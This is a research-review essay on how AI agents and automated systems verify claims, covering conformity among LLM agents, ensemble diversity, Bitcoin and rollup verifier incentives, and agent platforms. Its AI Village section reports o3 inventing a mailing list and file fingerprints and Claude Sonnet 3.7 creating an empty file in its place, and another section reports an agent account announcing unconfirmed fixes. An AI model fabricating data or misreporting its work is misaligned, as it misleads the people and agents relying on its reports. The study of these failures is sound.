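In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) removed the reward for matching. They gave nine language models 100 pairs of opposing positions, from gun control to cats or dogs. In each step, one agent saw a list of everyone else's positions and stated which it wanted to support. If *m* is the share of agents that support the first position minus the share that support the second, the probability of choosing the first was close to

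½ × (1 + tanh[*β*(*m* + *h*)]),

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The strength of conformity is *β*, and *h* is the model's own leaning. A group can stay stuck on the position its members lean against if *β* is greater than 1 and the size of *h* is less than

√(1 − 1/*β*) − (1/*β*) × artanh √(1 − 1/*β*).

With *β* = 2, this limit is about 0.27. If *h* is 0.1, an agent that sees an even split chooses the favoured position 60% of the time, but one that sees everyone else oppose it chooses it less than 3% of the time. A group that starts almost united against the favoured position will therefore stay that way. If *h* is 0.3, the group will switch to the favoured position. By this test, groups could get stuck on more than 60% of the pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with a Gemini model and about 30% with a ChatGPT model.

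A temporary minority can push a group into such a state. De Marzo and colleagues took a group of 50 agents and added 35 stubborn ones, which never changed their position. On one issue, the group kept its new position after the stubborn agents left. In the example with *h* = 0.1, their equations imply that about 14 stubborn agents would move a group of 50 away from the position it favours, and about 6 would move it back.

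"Misalignment" here means only that a group settles against its members' leaning, and that leaning may be wrong. On a factual question, agents that verify and report what they find could act as the stubborn minority that frees a group from an error, but the agents in this experiment had only their leaning and the list, with no evidence to report.

### What restores variety

An external source of random numbers solves part of the problem. It reduced the average gap between the stated probabilities and the choices of Foster's six models from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3. But some models seldom used it when they had to choose their own strategy in a game. Gemma 4 drew a number in 7% of decisions when one prize was large. A designer who wants agents to verify 1% of claims should therefore set that probability and supply the random draw, as Foster recommends when the right probabilities are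 known. Each copy also needs its own draw.

Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choices more random, is a less reliable way to reduce matching among copies. It reduced matching in an experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, but copies still matched more often than people did. Asking a model to list many answers and then pick one at random also reduced matching. De Marzo and colleagues found that changing the temperature within a low range made no significant difference to how agents followed the majority.

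Having one model judge a claim several times can improve accuracy a little. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) had a small model judge 300 claims against fixed evidence. A single reading was right on 186 claims, and a majority vote over five readings, with the passages in a different order each time, was right on 196. They also tested a system in which one model audits evidence that others propose. Using an auditor from another model family did not make the system's verdicts more accurate or its errors more independent of the single judge's.

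Adding copies of the same model has limited value, especially if the copies talk to each other. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) found that thirty copies of a small Qwen model gave answers to hard multiple-choice questions that were about as varied as one agent's. On open-ended arithmetic, thirty copies that revised their answers alone were as varied as about six independent agents, but debate cut this to fewer than two. Part of the extra variety came from different wrong numbers. Teams that mixed three model families were more varied on every test, but were still equivalent to at most about two or three independent agents.

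Mixed teams are sometimes more accurate and sometimes less. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), a mixed team of eight beat the best single model on a logic test by 14 percentage points. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), teams that combined two small models did worse than copies of the better model in 6 of 8 comparisons. In Hossain and colleagues' test, adding the five open models to the six leading ones doubled the effective number, but the vote of all eleven was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

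Weaker agents can outvote a stronger one even if their errors are independent. If one agent is right 95% of the time and two others are right 70% of the time, their majority is right only 89% of the time. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) argues for this reason that variety helps only if the method for choosing among the answers is good enough. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority was right on only 84.3%, while the best model was right on 90.5%.

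Choosing panel members for what they add works better than mixing models at random. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced at most two whose errors overlapped with the others'. The replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd for accuracy, but the panels became 25% to 56% more diverse and slightly more accurate. This selection required items with known answers.

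Copies of one model can also find different things if they look in different places. Anthropic compared two ways of using Claude Mythos Preview to find security flaws in software. Agents that each searched an assigned part of the code found 21 flaws. A group that chose its own targets and shared its findings found 266, using about four times as many tokens. Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so the group missed 9 that the assigned agents found. About half of the flaws the group found were outside the areas assigned to the other agents, which explains some of the difference.

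Better ways of counting votes cannot replace such changes. Kohli weighted models by their accuracy and estimated their error patterns. Even with access to the correct answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters.

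## Automated agents in use

In an experiment, the researcher decides what each agent can see and what resources a check requires. Systems in use rarely record either, so most evidence about verification in them comes from its failures. Blockchains have the longest record of such failures.

### Miners that skip the check

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that grows one block at a time. In Bitcoin, and in Ethereum until 2022, computers called miners compete to add the next block for a reward. Before building on someone else's block, a miner should verify every transaction in it. Miners aren't paid for this work, and rivals that skip it get a head start on the next block. Luu, Teutsch and colleagues (2015) called this the verifier's dilemma and argued that rational miners have good reason to accept blocks without checking them.

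A miner that skips the check takes a personal risk, unlike an agent in the volunteer's dilemma. It loses its reward if it builds on an invalid block that other miners reject. As in the database example, whether checking is worthwhile therefore depends on what the others do, a point that both *How to verify computation with a rational network* (2016) and Wilcox (2015) make.

Wilcox wrote a week after skipped checks split Bitcoin's chain. Miners had planned to enforce a stricter rule on signatures once 950 of the last 1,000 blocks signalled support, and they reached that number early on 4 July 2015. A small miner that had not upgraded then produced a block that broke the new rule. Miners with roughly half of the network's computing power were not checking blocks in full, and some of them built on the invalid block. Bitcoin Wiki's *July 2015 chain forks* lists five further blocks on top of it,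 four from the mining group F2Pool and one from another group, AntPool. Software that checked blocks in full rejected all six, and this branch ended after about 100 minutes. A second invalid branch, of three blocks, began the next evening.

The blocks are public, but the explanation for them is partly an inference. All five later blocks in the first branch were empty apart from the miner's own reward. A miner that has not read the previous block cannot tell which waiting transactions it already contains, so it is safest to leave them all out. An empty block is not a reliable sign of this, though, since the last block of the second branch held 1,597 transactions. The timing also fits the estimate of one half. Bitcoin normally adds a block about every ten minutes, and these five averaged one every twenty, although five blocks are too few to determine the share precisely.

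Todd (2015) explained the miners' motive on the night of the first fork. New blocks take seconds or tens of seconds to spread, and that delay matters when profit margins are thin. Miners therefore ran modified software that started work on the longest chain they knew of before checking it. Todd added that a block invalid for any reason would have had the same effect. The problem was not visible in the miners' public signals, since 95% of recent blocks had supported the new rule while only about half of the computing power enforced it.

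### What skipping is worth

Alharby, Lunardi and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma*, argued that nobody could study the dilemma just by watching Ethereum. They measured how long a computer took to run about 324,000 real transactions and put the results into a simulation. A miner with a share *α* of the network's computing power produces that share of the blocks itself and has to check only the rest. If a block takes *T*_v seconds to verify and a new one appears every *T*_b seconds, skipping the checks raises the miner's income by roughly

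(1 − *α*) × *T*_v / *T*_b.

At the block size then in use, verifying a block took 0.23 seconds on average, and a new block appeared about every 12.4 seconds. A miner with 5% of the computing power would gain 1.8% by skipping verification according to the formula, and 1.7% according to the simulation. With blocks sixteen times as large, the simulated gain exceeded 20%. Large miners gain less because they have fewer of other people's blocks to check.

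These figures assume that every block is valid and that most other miners verify. They show the incentive to be the first to skip verification, but not how many miners skipped it. One remedy Alharby and colleagues simulated was a special node that deliberately produces invalid blocks, so that miners who skip the check sometimes lose their rewards.

The problem is harder in later systems called optimistic rollups, which process transactions away from the main blockchain and post the results there. The system accepts a result unless a validator proves it false within a set period. A validator paid only for catching errors earns nothing if results are never false. *Incentive Non-Compatibility of Optimistic Rollups* (2023) concludes that the incentives do not support the behaviour these systems rely on. Suppose a check costs 1 unit and one result in 10,000 is false. A lone validator would need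 a bounty of more than 10,000 units per error. If the system also planted a false result one time in a hundred, a bounty of about 100 units would be enough.

*Accountable Safety for Rollups* (2022) describes two designs in which the reward for checking does not depend on how often anyone cheats. Truebit makes nodes post occasional invalid results, and Arbitrum introduced "attention challenges", which penalise validators that have not done the computation. A larger deposit at risk is not a substitute for these designs, because it leaves the rate of cheating unchanged in the equilibrium that *opML* (2024) derives for machine-learning results posted to a blockchain, as in the audit model described earlier.

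None of this work measures how many validators check. When nobody cheats, a rollup validator has almost nothing to post, so observers can't tell whether it is checking. *Looking for Attention* (2025) proposes testing validators at random. The tests would give validators a reason to check, and the pass rate would show roughly how many did.

Evidence from blockchains applies only partly to language models. A node's check is exact, takes a predictable amount of time and gives every node the same result. The node's owner usually decides once, through its software, whether it will check at all. A language-model agent can decide whether to check each claim, may judge the claim wrongly, and often loses nothing by passing on an error. The 2015 fork is therefore evidence about how node owners respond to incentives.

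### Ten claimed fixes

Some AI agents also announce checks that others may rely on. In *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, Lei and Lei (2026) examined announcements on AITRAP, a live platform where 19 agents build a shared store of solved problems. Between the end of August and 12 October 2026, a coordinating account sent the others 179 announcements. In them, it claimed to have made ten specific changes to the platform's code, and Lei and Lei looked for each change in the file the announcement named.

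They confirmed six of the ten. Of the other four:

- Two changes were in a different file from the one named.
- One was in a file with the right name, but in a directory that the search did not cover.
- One failed the test for a reason that Lei and Lei could not reproduce, since the code does appear in a file with the right name.

All ten pieces of code therefore turned up somewhere. Lei and Lei suggest that some of the fixes may not exist, but their own breakdown suggests that the directions to them were wrong or ambiguous. They did not run the code, so even the six confirmed fixes may not work. They also required each file to have changed after its fix was announced, and three had not. This test is not very informative, because an agent that makes a fix before announcing it leaves a timestamp earlier than the announcement.

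Ten claims from one platform cannot support a general error rate. A human author operates the account that made the announcements, so some of the mistakes may be a person's. The authors also checked the claims themselves. They did not record whether other agents tested an announcement before relying on it, though one incident may suggest that some agents were watching. In a stress test, an account that the authors run withdrew 50 entries from the store at once. The platform's monitoring missed it, and someone else's agent raised the alarm in a public post at least six hours later.

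### Argument on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents, opened in January 2026. By 3 March it had about 2.85 million agents and 12.1 million comments, according to *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026). Humans can read the site, but only agents are meant to post.

Most of these agents do not hold conversations. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) studied 27,269 agents over nine days and classed 88.8% of comments as shallow. Only 4.1% of the links between agents ran both ways. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) reports that Williams and Ferdinand found far less two-way contact than on Reddit or Bluesky. Long disputes over a claim must be uncommon, because they would create two-way links. A single correction that got no answer would not show up in the 4.1% figure.

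Agents sometimes object to one another. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they spoke up when others broke a community's norms. They rarely let a conflict escalate and tended to stop replying. But these objections were to conduct, and an agent can enforce a community's style without checking whether what its members say is true.

Other measurements are even harder to interpret. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) describes a study by Wang and colleagues in which the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes. Herding could produce this pattern, but so could differences in quality or the order in which the site displays posts. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026) found less toxic language in 485 Moltbook threads than in human discussions, but agents may disagree politely or repeat the same falsehood in hostile language.

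It is also unclear who or what is responsible for the behaviour. *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) traces several patterns to the software that assembles each agent's input, and says it is unknown whether the agents learn from one another. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) makes no claims about where posts come from or what their authors believe, because the site's checks on accounts are imperfect.

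### An invented package

In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traced a single error for the security company Aikido. On 17 October 2025, someone added 47 skill files written by a language model to a public collection of tools for agents. At least two of the files contained instructions for agents to download and run react-codeshift, a software package that did not exist. The model had apparently merged the names of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod.

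The error spread as people copied the collection. About a hundred copies kept the file in its original place, and one user put it in more than thirty projects. Someone translated it into Japanese, and someone else changed the command that runs the package but kept the package's name. By January 2026 the name appeared in 237 projects. Eriksen found the name by searching for commands that named packages nobody had registered. On 14 January he registered it, before an attacker could use it to distribute malicious code.

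The original file, the copies and the downloads are all documented. The package was downloaded about 74 times on the first day and 12 times over the next five. Eriksen attributes the first-day downloads to automated mirrors and security scanners. He infers that the later 12 came from agents following the skill files, because downloads of an unused package normally fall to zero after the first day. That is plausible, but the counts do not show who downloaded the package.

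The search could not confirm Eriksen's further claim that nobody had ever verified the name, because anyone who had looked up the package and deleted the line would not appear in the results. The 237 copies also do not represent 237 decisions to trust the file, since people who copy a project can copy files that nobody has read. But a single lookup would have exposed the error, so the effort of checking cannot explain why so many copies survived. An agent that searched for the name would have found hundreds of apparent confirmations that all came from one source.

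### An invented mailing list

In the AI Village, a public project by the research group AI Digest, agents with their own computers pursue a shared goal and talk in a group chat. Kozobarich writes in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* that it has grown from four agents running two hours a day to 27 running eight. In spring 2025, the agents were organising an event in San Francisco. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, OpenAI's o3 made up a mailing list of 93 people and told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look it up. Sonnet instead created an empty file with the list's name.

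The agents stored the list in their memories as a fact, and all four spent four days looking for it. Visitors to the chat repeatedly told them that it had never existed. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the project's helpdesk. AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* reproduces a message in which an organiser told the agents that one of them had probably invented the information and all had then recorded it. According to a summary on the same page, o3 gave digital fingerprints for files that were not there. A language model wrote the summary, which carries a warning that it may be inaccurate.

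Humans caught the error here, although the agents searched often enough that a simple count of checks would have made them look diligent. Each search was a kind of check, but the agents treated each failure as a reason to search again, when it should also have made them less sure. Suppose an agent is 95% sure that a file exists, and a search would find an existing file 70% of the time. After three independent searches that find nothing, the agent should be only about 34% sure.

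### Measuring the share of verifiers

No one seems to have published a measurement of the share of verifiers in a deployed population of AI agents. The closest figure for any automated system is an estimate that about half of Bitcoin's computing power was checking blocks in July 2015.

Eriksen's download counts suggest that a few agents ran the command, but nobody knows how many others read the file and looked the package up first. To calculate the share of agents that verify, researchers would need a log of every agent that read a claim and then used or rejected it. The log would have to show what each agent did in between, such as which files it opened and which tests it ran. Opening another agent's summary would not count as verifying, because the agent would still be deferring.

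Lei and Lei kept some of the other records that such a study needs. For each claim, they saved the announcement's identifier, the relevant times, a fingerprint of the file and the result of each test. The claim they could not reproduce shows that the exact test matters too. Researchers would also need each agent's instructions, to separate the checks it chose to make from those it was told to make. They would also need to know who runs each account, since Lei and Lei note that one party may operate several.

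Without complete logs, a platform could roughly estimate how often agents verify claims by planting errors, which blockchain designers use as an incentive to check. Suppose the planted claims are false but harmless, and a check exposes one 75% of the time. If agents reject 30% of the planted claims, and never reject one without checking it, they are verifying about 40% of them. The estimate would be too high if agents recognised the planted claims as tests and checked them more carefully than the rest.
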